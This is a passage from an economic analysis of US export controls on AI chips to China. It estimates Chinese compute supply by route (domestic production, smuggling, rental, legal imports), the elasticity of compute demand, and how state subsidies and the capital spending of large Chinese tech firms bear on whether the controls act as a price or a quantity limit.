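| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The elasticity of supply also depends on how long sellers have to respond. A chip factory running at full capacity cannot produce more next month at any price, but its owner can eventually build another. Any ceiling on compute therefore applies only over some period.

### Why more money may not buy more chips

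Domestic production comes up against a shortage of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and breaks the total down by the memory each chip needs:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 of the 910C, with high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025
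- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled high-bandwidth memory

Only the last group, about 5 per cent of the total, depends on memory that Huawei could quickly buy more of by paying smugglers more. The 910C group is also a problem for 2027, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. At the conversion rate ChinaTalk uses, those chips provide about 330,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei will make this year.

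Analysts disagree about whether the processor dies are also a limit. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Huawei has hit a ceiling because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its dies, is stuck with an older manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of them. Both claims can be true if the old process limits how fast each chip is and memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI takes roughly this view, and expects the speed of each chip to become the more important constraint from 2028.

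Smugglers did respond to demand before 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because a larger share were Blackwells, which provide more compute per chip. Judging by the price records, a premium of 20 to 50 per cent was enough to attract sellers during this growth.

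That supply may have depended on a few large operations. Epoch AI lists publicly alleged cases in which about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate channels, and two of them, involving Supermicro employees and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent. The allegations are mostly unproven, and large schemes may be easier to detect. But if the list is typical, a single prosecution can remove a big share of the supply, and hundreds of small dealers can't replace it at any price. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist in November, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China.

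When a licence is refused, offering more money has no direct effect. A Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 from Nvidia even at twice the price, and buying an H200 requires approval from both Washington and Beijing. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have more combined peak performance than all the foreign chips China had bought legally by the start of 2026, so Beijing could raise the limit on legal purchases by deciding to let them in.

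Unrestricted buyers also face shortages. IFP reports that advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them are all heavily oversubscribed in 2026, and that some customers offer double the usual price to secure supply. Chinese companies would struggle to get all the chips they want even without the controls. If world output is fixed for now, the controls mainly affect who gets the chips. IFP argues that making H200s for China would almost certainly use capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

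A frontier training run also needs its chips in one place. A country could have millions of chips spread over hundreds of sites and owners and still have no company able to connect 30,000 of them. Smuggling and renting, the easier routes, don't help much, because smugglers sell a few servers at a time and the November rule requires a licence for a data centre that rents Chinese companies more than 757 H100s. But CSIS judged that China had access to enough GPUs to match the leading American runs of 2025, which used about 100,000. The limit on a single run therefore depends more on how willing companies are to pool their chips, or how far Beijing can make them, than on the national total.

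### Compute available to China by route

The table collects published estimates, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The first column of figures gives ChinaTalk's estimates of chips bought up to about the end of 2025, with 90 per cent ranges. The second is a rough calculation of the amount added in 2026.

| Route | Available around the start of 2026 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 (395–570) | 60–380 |
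| Chinese designs made in China | 904 (560–1,100), including those made abroad | 1,050 |
| Chinese designs made abroad | – | 170–770 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 (194–1,345) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026 (600–1,800) | about 0 |
| Total | 2,842 (1,800–4,800) | 1,760–2,680 |

Nvidia's reported sales imply legal imports of 60,000 H200s, which is the lower figure. The higher figure is 80,000 H200s plus a million chips that need no licence, a number from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. The export limit keeps each licence-free chip below about 30 per cent of an H100's performance. Imports matter much less than they did. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst who puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55 per cent in 2025, and TrendForce's *China's Aggressive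 Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expected domestic designs to take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market in 2026.

The figures for Chinese designs start from Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the 2026 supply of Chinese AI chips at 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas. If all of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are made in China, other designers get about a million chips made in China and a million made abroad. ChinaTalk's data imply that the average chip from these smaller designers has had 17 per cent of an H100's performance, so each million chips equals 170,000 H100s. Newer designs are more powerful, so the upper figure for chips made abroad assumes they match Huawei's 910C. However, the November rule tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories,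 according to Rhodium Group.

The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, on the assumption that 2026 was similar. It could easily be too high or too low, since the price a smuggler could get rose about fivefold while prosecutors closed some of the largest channels.

The total for the end of 2026 is between 4.6 million and 5.5 million. IFP's estimate, published in October, was 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). In IFP's breakdown, rented chips make up 24 per cent and smuggled ones 22 per cent, or roughly a million each, according to 정's *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026). The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because researchers in this small field borrow one another's data. For example, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both draw on the same earlier think-tank study and the same court cases to estimate smuggling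 to the end of 2025, though Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is almost 50 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's total from the computing that Chinese models need, and again got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that training and serving those models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that China uses only 20 per cent of its fleet at a time. At 30 per cent, the total would be 1.9 million, so this method supports the 2.8 million figure only if the 20 per cent assumption is right.

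If a country leaves four-fifths of its computing capacity idle, a shortage of chips cannot fully explain its shortage of computing. It could double its output by scheduling work better, repairing faulty machines and letting companies rent one another's spare time. Many of the idle chips may be too old, too scattered or too poorly supported by software to help with the work that needs more computing. Even so, a high price gives their owners a reason to fix some of these problems, which makes the supply of usable FLOP more elastic than the supply of chips.

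### Signs of a ceiling

Anyone trying to tell a ceiling from a high price can look for the following:

- Prices rise sharply, but deliveries do not.
- Sellers run out of stock or quote waiting times of months or years.
- Companies ration computing among their teams or customers instead of charging more for it.
- Companies with money to spend cancel or postpone projects because they cannot get chips.

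Comparing prices with deliveries is the most reliable test, because it measures the elasticity of supply directly. Waiting lists are more ambiguous, because they form when a seller charges less than buyers would pay, as Nvidia often does even in America. If the seller raised its price far enough, the waiting list would vanish while the number of chips stayed the same. The presence or absence of a waiting list therefore doesn't establish whether supply has a ceiling.

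All four signs appeared in some form in 2026. Kok and colleagues report that in November buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, and that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity. Nvidia could fill only a small share of the orders for its workstation cards, and resellers in Shenzhen ran out of B300 servers while asking prices were five times those of a year before.

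DeepSeek also began to ration its free service. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes daily caps, a limit on message length and long conversations being cut off. This is weak evidence of a limit on quantity, because a company that could buy all the computing it wanted, but at four times the American price, would also restrict users who bring in no revenue. Rationing among a company's own teams would be stronger evidence. If a team with a larger budget still can't get more chips, the limit is on quantity, but companies seldom publish how they divide chips among teams.

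The clearest evidence comes from the rental market after 19 November. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. ByteDance is rich, but a higher rent would not have removed the risk that Washington might not allow the business. In the same week, Tencent's president said that reduced access could lengthen the development of a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Both men have an interest in portraying the rule as harmful, but neither said the problem was cost.

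Over 2026 as a whole, however, the computing available to Chinese companies grew by about 60 per cent, if both ChinaTalk's starting figure and IFP's year-end figure are right, so China did not face a fixed ceiling. Before the November rule, IFP expected the total to almost double in 2027, to 8.8 million H100-equivalents, and the rented part to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million. Rental abroad was the most elastic route, because providers could order more Nvidia chips and charge close to the world price for them. The rule therefore removed the part of China's supply that behaved most like the fixed wedge in the tariff example.

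Demand was rising at the same time. Alibaba announced strong growth in its AI cloud business on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Deliveries help show how much of the price rise came from demand, because stronger demand should increase them and tighter rules should reduce them. By this test, most of 2026 looks like rising demand on a steep supply curve, because price and quantity both rose. Late November looks like a cut in supply, because suppliers halted shipments while Chinese rents rose.

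Even this distinction is blurred, because some of the rise in demand was a response to the controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reports that Chinese companies hurried to rent capacity abroad in the week before the rule because they expected new restrictions.

In December 2026, whether controls act as a price or a limit on quantity depends on how a buyer gets compute. A start-up that needs a few hundred rented chips still faces a price. The supply of licensed H200s, legal workstation cards and large foreign clusters is nearly fixed. Chinese-made and smuggled chips fall in between, because their supply rises slowly and at a steeply increasing price.

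Whether controls act as a price or a limit on quantity also depends on the company. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank quoted by Kok and colleagues, expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to do best if companies compete for domestic computing, because they already own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. Even when the national supply is fixed, a rich company can outbid a poorer one, so the limit acts as a high price for the rich company, while the company it outbids gets nothing.

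### Bans on chip varieties in a trade model

Funke and Wende modelled the controls in 2022 as bans on particular kinds of chip. Their model divides the world economy into the United States, China and everyone else. It has five industries, including cutting-edge chips, which buyers find hard to replace, and lower-grade chips, which they can replace easily. A ban removes a given share of chip varieties from the Chinese market but does not limit how much Chinese companies buy of the remaining varieties.

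Chinese GDP falls by just over 0.6 per cent if the United States alone bans 80 per cent of its varieties, and by about 0.3 per cent if it bans half. If other countries join in banning 80 per cent of cutting-edge varieties, the fall is almost 1.1 per cent in the year after the ban begins. The American economy also loses, but less. American chipmakers shrink, while Chinese makers of lower-grade chips increase their revenue. When the United States acts alone, chipmakers elsewhere gain customers.

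The paper also models a 400 per cent export tariff in place of the other countries' ban. This multiplies the price by five, so a buyer with a fixed budget imports 80 per cent less. China loses about as much GDP as under the ban, but for different reasons. Under the tariff, every variety of chip stays on sale and Chinese buyers pay large sums to foreign governments, whereas under the ban they pay no tax but have fewer kinds of chip to choose from.

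A simple cost model leaves out the loss of variety. Under the earlier lost-variety formula, banning 80 per cent of a group of equally important chips multiplies the group's cost index by 1.5 if the elasticity of substitution is 5, and by 2.2 if it is 3. The trade model also includes losses in the industries that use chips. China's GDP was about $18 trillion in 2022, so a loss of 0.6 per cent is about $110 billion a year. The extra cost of buying $50 billion worth of AI computing at a penalty of 24 to 50 per cent was only $12 billion to $25 billion. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, because Funke and Wende's bans cover cutting-edge chips of all kinds, not only those for AI.

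Their model cannot show whether there is a limit on the quantity of compute, because it lets the remaining chipmakers expand to meet demand. Huawei lacks the memory to do so in 2026. The model also measures losses in GDP, where losing the 30,000th chip of a training cluster counts no more than losing any other chip.

### Extra cost or denied quantity

People who describe the controls as an extra cost emphasize that a determined state can pay it. CSIS considers it decisive whether China can concentrate enough computing in at least one laboratory to match American capabilities, and a country can do that while its total stays far behind. IFP estimates, according to ServerNews, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for AI training as China but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, which gives this view some support. According to Rhodium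 Group, Jensen Huang and others oppose tighter controls because they want to keep China dependent on American chips.

The opposing view is that the controls deny China a quantity of computing power that money can't replace. CFR calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power made in 2026 as China. The higher figure counts the Blackwell chips' speed on 4-bit numbers. IFP also concludes that Nvidia's sales take few customers from Huawei.

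That conclusion depends on whether Chinese factories sell everything they can make. If they produce 100 units at full capacity and China imports 20, China has 120 in total. If they have spare capacity and the imports cause customers to cancel 15 domestic orders, it has only 105. Waiting lists of over a year suggest the first case was closer to the truth in late 2026. The second becomes more likely as Chinese memory production grows, and in Rhodium Group's scenarios this growth matters more than any other factor by 2030. Strict enforcement doubles the ratio of American to Chinese computing in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if it grows fast.

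The two camps also differ over what harm an additional chip does, which affects the kind of control Washington should want. In 1974 Martin Weitzman compared fixing a price with fixing a quantity when the regulator cannot predict demand. A tariff lets the quantity drift away from the intended level, while a quota lets the price drift. With straight-line curves, the tariff's expected advantage is

v × (b − h) / (2b²)

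In this formula, v is the variance of the unexpected change in what buyers will pay, b is the steepness of the demand curve, and h is how fast the harm from one more chip grows as the total rises. If every chip does the same harm, h is zero and a tariff is better. If the harm is small until a developer has enough chips for a dangerous project and then jumps, h is large near that point and a quota is better. The formula treats the buyers' benefit as a gain, which the US government might not, so it is more useful for comparing the arguments than for setting a limit.

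Rhodium Group traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that fully automating this work could give the leader a decisive advantage within months, which implies a large h. Huang and his allies expect a more gradual effect, which implies a small h. The 2026 terms for the H200 combined a 25 per cent charge on each chip with a cap on the number each company could buy.

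## How demand for compute responds to price in a state-backed economy

If export controls double the price of effective compute, a wedge of 2, a company could buy the same amount and pay twice as much, or keep to its budget and buy half as much. Which of these it comes closer to doing depends on its elasticity of compute demand, ε. No published study appears to measure ε directly for companies that train large models, so any estimate has to come from related evidence.

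### The quantity and spending rules

Suppose that ε is the same at every price. The quantity a company wants is then Q = A × p^(−ε), where p is the cost of a usable FLOP and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how many users the company has. A free buyer pays p and a denied buyer pays w × p. Dividing the second buyer's quantity by the first's removes A and p:

quantity ratio = (w × p)^(−ε) / p^(−ε) = w^(−ε)

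Spending is price times quantity, so the denied buyer's spending changes by a factor of

w × w^(−ε) = w^(1−ε)

| ε | Quantity if w = 2 | Spending if w = 2 | Quantity if w = 4 | Spending if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

At an ε of 0, the company buys the same amount of computing whatever the price. A laboratory committed to one training run of a fixed size behaves like this, and the controls raise its costs without reducing its computing. At an ε of 1, the company spends a fixed budget, so a higher price reduces only the quantity it buys. Above 1, it gives up so many uses of computing that its total spending falls too. A drop in Chinese AI spending could then mean that the controls were reducing computing, rather than that Chinese companies had found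 a cheaper way to get it.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same threshold to falling prices. When AI becomes cheaper, total spending on it rises only if the elasticity is above 1. People in the AI industry call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

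The rules assume that every unit costs the same, which isn't true for a buyer with several routes. In the earlier supply-curve example, the company pays 2.0 for each unit from Chinese-made chips once it has used up its 40 rented units. If a free buyer would take 100 units and ε is 1, the fiftieth unit is worth 2.0 to the company, so it stops there. It spends 44 on rented units and 20 on units from Chinese-made chips, a total of 64, compared with the free buyer's 100.

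### What sets the elasticity

Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out how a company's demand for one input depends on the rest of its business. For a competitive company whose unit costs do not depend on its size,

ε = k × δ + (1 − k) × σₗ

- k is compute's share of the company's total costs
- δ is the elasticity of demand for what the company sells
- σₗ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and the company's other inputs, mainly researchers

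The first term covers the customers the company loses when it passes on the cost of compute. The second covers the compute it replaces with people. The table shows ε when δ is 1.

| σₗ | k = 40% | k = 60% | k = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A larger compute share raises ε if researchers are a poor substitute for compute and lowers it if they are a good one. If customers will buy the best model at almost any price, δ is close to zero and every figure in the table is lower.

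Better algorithms reduce the compute a company needs for a given capability, but they do not always reduce the compute it buys. An improvement that doubles what each FLOP achieves halves the price of a given capability. The company's compute purchases then change by a factor of 2^(ε−1), where ε is the absolute price elasticity of demand, so they fall if ε is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. According to Epoch AI, the effect also depends on the kind of improvement. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, mostly helps companies catch up cheaply, while the improvements in DeepSeek's V3 model should also work at the largest scale, which makes bigger training runs more worthwhile.

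A company needs access to capital to keep its ε below 1, because its spending then has to rise with the wedge. A start-up that has already raised all the money it can get cannot spend more, so its ε is 1. A company that can borrow may keep up its purchases for several years, until lenders want to see a return.

Fear of falling behind lowers ε when rivals keep buying. OpenAI does not pay the wedge, so a Chinese company that cuts back on compute loses ground to it. The company can cut back more freely if it competes only with Chinese rivals, which also pay the wedge. If Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all cut their compute by a third, none of them gains on the others. A company competing for Chinese users may therefore respond more to price than one trying to build the world's best model.

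### How far researchers can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σₗ for research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. It compares each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σₗ was 2.58. On that estimate, a wedge of 2 would cut research compute per employee to a sixth.

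Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run instead of by FLOP. This may be the better measure because, as models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything about the largest ones. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that staff could not replace it. This version gives a σₗ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σₗ is zero, a company that keeps its training runs the same size uses the same research compute per employee at any wedge.

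The data are not enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so only the number of staff can vary. The estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence of how a company would adjust its experiments if they became more expensive.

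Later theoretical papers lean towards a low σₗ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models labour, experimental compute, training compute and data as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can hold up progress. For example, a company with plenty of data could lack the compute to learn from it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says experimental compute could be a strong complement to researchers, but it cites Whitfill and Wu for this and adds no new measurement.

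A company can reduce its exposure to the wedge by replacing compute with human researchers, whose wages the controls do not raise. This helps less when AI agents do the research, because the agents run on chips and the company pays the wedge on their work too.

### What the price evidence measures

Epoch AI argued in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, that more efficient AI would raise spending on compute. The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods. If AI can easily replace things people already pay for, such as human labour, cheaper AI leads people to spend less on those things and more on AI. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, give the algebra for AI's share of spending, r. With a fixed total budget, it implies that the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1 + (σₐ − 1)(1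 − r), where σₐ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work. When r is small, this is close to σₐ.

The evidence for a high σₐ is historical. According to Epoch AI, the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold. But AI also gained new capabilities over that period, so A in the demand formula grew as the price fell. Spending on computers in general is less clear evidence. It grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of American GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computing kept getting cheaper.

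Epoch AI's argument concerns spending across a whole economy over decades, so it is a poor guide to what Tencent will do next year. If it is right, though, China will not simply pay more. With an elasticity above 1, a higher price reduces spending, so the controls would leave both China's computing and its AI budget smaller than they would otherwise have been.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) assumes, rather than estimates, price elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 for AI computing in the United States. The range of 0.2 to 0.7 comes from research on internet services and Bitcoin, and 1.2 is a high case. Changing the elasticity moved electricity demand by no more than 5 per cent, and the paper concludes that AI computing responds weakly to price. But a change of 0.5 in the elasticity can have so small an effect only if prices in the model change by about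 10 per cent. At a wedge of 4, a buyer would keep 76 per cent of its computing if the elasticity were 0.2, and 19 per cent if it were 1.2.

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities from daily prices and sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. Developers pay by the token, and several companies often sell access to the same openly available model at different prices. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models cost more and attract more users. Comparing sellers of the same model gave 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between sellers gave 1.11.

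At an elasticity of 1.11, a seller that raises its price by 1 per cent loses about 1.1 per cent of its sales, many of them to another seller of the same model. OpenRouter's software makes some of these switches automatically. A developer who switches uses as much computing as before, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of total demand is substantially lower, at least in the short run.

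OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers a sale of two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Both began at half price, and after OpenAI cut its list prices on 30 July, the total discount was 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. Average daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Dividing the logarithm of the rise in use by that of the fall in price gives elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

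Most of the increase in use of Terra and Luna came from users switching models. The two models' share of all tokens on the marketplace rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and three quarters of that gain came from the share of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, which implies that total use of the marketplace grew by only 10 to 15 per cent. Use of Sol, an OpenAI model that stayed at full price, grew by 11 per cent in the same weeks, so the discounts had little visible effect on total use.

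Even for the two models, the effect of price on use is uncertain. Both were launched on 9 July, so they would probably have gained users anyway. When the marketplace discount ended, their prices roughly doubled, but daily use rose by another 38 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew by 32 per cent between June and July, apparently because it took customers from rivals. However, nearly all of that period came before the price cuts.

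Export controls leave a company much less room to avoid the price wedge by switching models, because they raise the cost of running or training any model on the company's own chips. The price of a token can also change while the price of computing stays the same, because OpenAI can accept a lower profit or find a cheaper way to run the model.

For a large company over a year or two, a reasonable working range for ε is 0.5 to 1. The marketplace estimates of about 1.1 are too high for total demand, and research compute seems hard to replace. For a start-up with a fixed budget, ε is 1. Over five years or more, ε could be higher, since companies can redesign their products, train new staff or leave the business. This range is a judgement, and one good study of how a large laboratory responded to a change in its compute costs could overturn it.

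### Soft budget constraints and subsidies

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of a soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why socialist factories used so much labour and material. The state usually covered their losses, so their managers had little reason to economise. Similarly, a company that expects a ministry or state bank to cover any overspending has little reason to buy less compute when the price rises, so its ε moves towards zero. A fixed grant doesn't have this effect, because the company still gains from every yuan it saves.

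State support can therefore affect demand in two ways. If the government pays a share g of the price, the company responds to a wedge of (1 − g) × w, with the same ε as before. If the company expects a rescue, its ε is lower. Both can lead to the same purchases and spending. At a wedge of 4, a company with an ε of 1 and a 50 per cent subsidy buys half as much computing as a free buyer, and it and the state together spend twice as much. An unsubsidised company with an ε of 0.5 buys and spends the same amounts. The two companies differ only when the wedge changes. At a wedge of 8, the subsidised company buys 25 per cent as much computing as a free buyer, and the unsubsidised one buys 35 per cent.

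Kornai also expected factories with soft budget constraints to hoard scarce materials. ChinaTalk assumes that China uses only a fifth of its AI chips at a time, which would be consistent with hoarding, though chips could also sit idle for other reasons.

Several kinds of Chinese support were in place by 2025:

- Electricity: the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.
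- Compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing: Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year.
- State funds: a national AI investment fund began in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan.
- Bank credit: in the same month, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years.

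Halving the electricity bill lowers the wedge on a Huawei 910C only from 1.36 to 1.29.

The other measures can be compared with the extra cost of a wedge. A buyer of computing worth $50 billion a year at American prices would pay an extra $50 billion a year for the same amount under a wedge of 2, and an extra $150 billion under a wedge of 4. The table assumes that the national fund spends its money over five years and that the Bank of China lends the full trillion yuan at 3 percentage points below the market rate. The subsidy in a loan is only the interest saved, because the borrower has to repay the principal.

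| Support | Value per year | Share of the bill if w = 2 | Share of the bill if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai and Shenzhen vouchers | $0.16 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| National AI fund | $1.8 billion | 4% | 1% |
| Bank of China credit | $4.5 billion | 9% | 3% |

Other cities also offer vouchers, so the true total is higher, but it would have to be several times higher to cover even a wedge of 2. The vouchers may still matter a great deal to a start-up that rents a few hundred chips.

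Public purchasing and investment are much larger. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cites a Bank of America estimate that AI capital spending in China might reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) in 2025. In June 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that the bank attributed up to 400 billion yuan of such spending to government. This money pays for whole data centres rather than offsetting the wedge, so at a wedge of 2 it buys half as much computing as it would without the controls. This spending may also respond little to price, since officials with construction targets lose nothing personally if chips cost more.

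### Whether a state will pay any price

If China will pay any price for computing, the evidence should appear first in the accounts of its largest buyers, which are private companies. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports Alibaba's results for the quarter to September 2026, and *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (东方财富网, 2026) covers Tencent's. ByteDance does not publish accounts, but *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) describes its spending plans, and *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives its profit margin.

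| Company | Capital spending | Change on a year earlier | Effect on finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter | Up 60% | 34.5 billion yuan more cash went out than came in |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan in the quarter | Up 527% | 69.1 billion yuan more cash went out than came in |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion under discussion for 2026 | More than double | Net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to 16.7% in early 2026 |

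Tencent's spending rose steeply in a year when chips became more expensive, but the wedge alone can't explain the increase, so it isn't good evidence of a very low ε. Even at an ε of 0, spending rises only in proportion to price, so Tencent's cost per FLOP would have had to rise more than sixfold. The price of Huawei's 910C rose by only about 22 per cent over most of 2026. Nearly all the growth must have come from higher demand at any given price, as Tencent and its customers found more uses for AI.

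An unusually low starting point also distorts the comparison. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) reports that Tencent's capital spending fell by 24 per cent to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* reports that Tencent had enough GPUs for its internal needs. Both reports can be right if Tencent had enough GPUs for its own products but too few to rent to customers. Either way, the fall does not show that ε is above 1, because price did not cause it.

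Part of the increase in spending went to higher prices rather than more computing. Alibaba named higher prices for chip components as one cause of its 60 per cent rise in spending. If those prices had raised its costs by 20 per cent, it would have got only a third more computing. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance also faced rising memory costs and gave domestic chips a larger share of its budget, partly to follow Beijing's wishes.

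The money has come mainly from profits, shareholders and commercial lenders. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that banks offered ByteDance enough to enlarge its planned loan. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, and its interest rate started at only 0.68 percentage points above a standard American benchmark, according to 丁. ByteDance can therefore keep buying at a high price without a soft budget constraint, but its lenders expect repayment.

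ByteDance could not keep raising its spending to offset a higher wedge indefinitely. Suppose that its $70 billion all goes on computing at an average wedge of 1.4. The same computing would cost $100 billion at a wedge of 2 and $200 billion at a wedge of 4. 丁 reports that ByteDance might spend at most $100 billion on AI in 2027, so at a wedge of 2 the entire increase would go on higher prices. $200 billion is far more than it could afford, as The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* implies a profit of about $40 billion a year.

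Alibaba's plans show that even an eager buyer of compute has spending limits. In November 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, thought a three-year budget of 380 billion yuan might be too small (TechNode, 2025). By May 2026 the company had made its first operating loss since 2021, and Wu still put AI growth ahead of profit (Bloomberg, *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential*, 2026). GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) reports that nearly all of Alibaba's server cards were in use. In November, when Wu said that Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans, he also forecast positive cash flow by the second half of 2028. A company with unlimited state backing would probably not need such a target.

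Alibaba's Wu has said that an investment in AI computing pays for itself within three years. If payback takes exactly three years, a server that costs 100 brings in about 33 a year after running costs, or 133 over an assumed four-year life. At a price above 133, Alibaba would lose money on the server unless customers paid more. Its demand for chips to rent out could become very elastic once the price had risen by a third. Rental prices for computing in China have risen, which raises that limit, but customers' budgets restrict how far rental prices can rise.

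Smaller laboratories reach their spending limit sooner. 凤凰网科技 reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI start-ups, began raising $5 billion through shares and convertible bonds. At December's grey-market price, that would just about pay for the servers in the earlier training-run example, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

The central government could pay far more than it does now. With a wedge of 4, computing worth $50 billion would cost an extra $150 billion, or about 1 trillion yuan. That is nearly 5 per cent of China's annual general public budget revenue of about 22 trillion yuan, and more than half of the official defence budget. Beijing could decide that AI was worth this, but it would have to spend less on something else or borrow more, and local governments already have heavy debts. If the supply of chips could not grow, most of the money would only push up their price.

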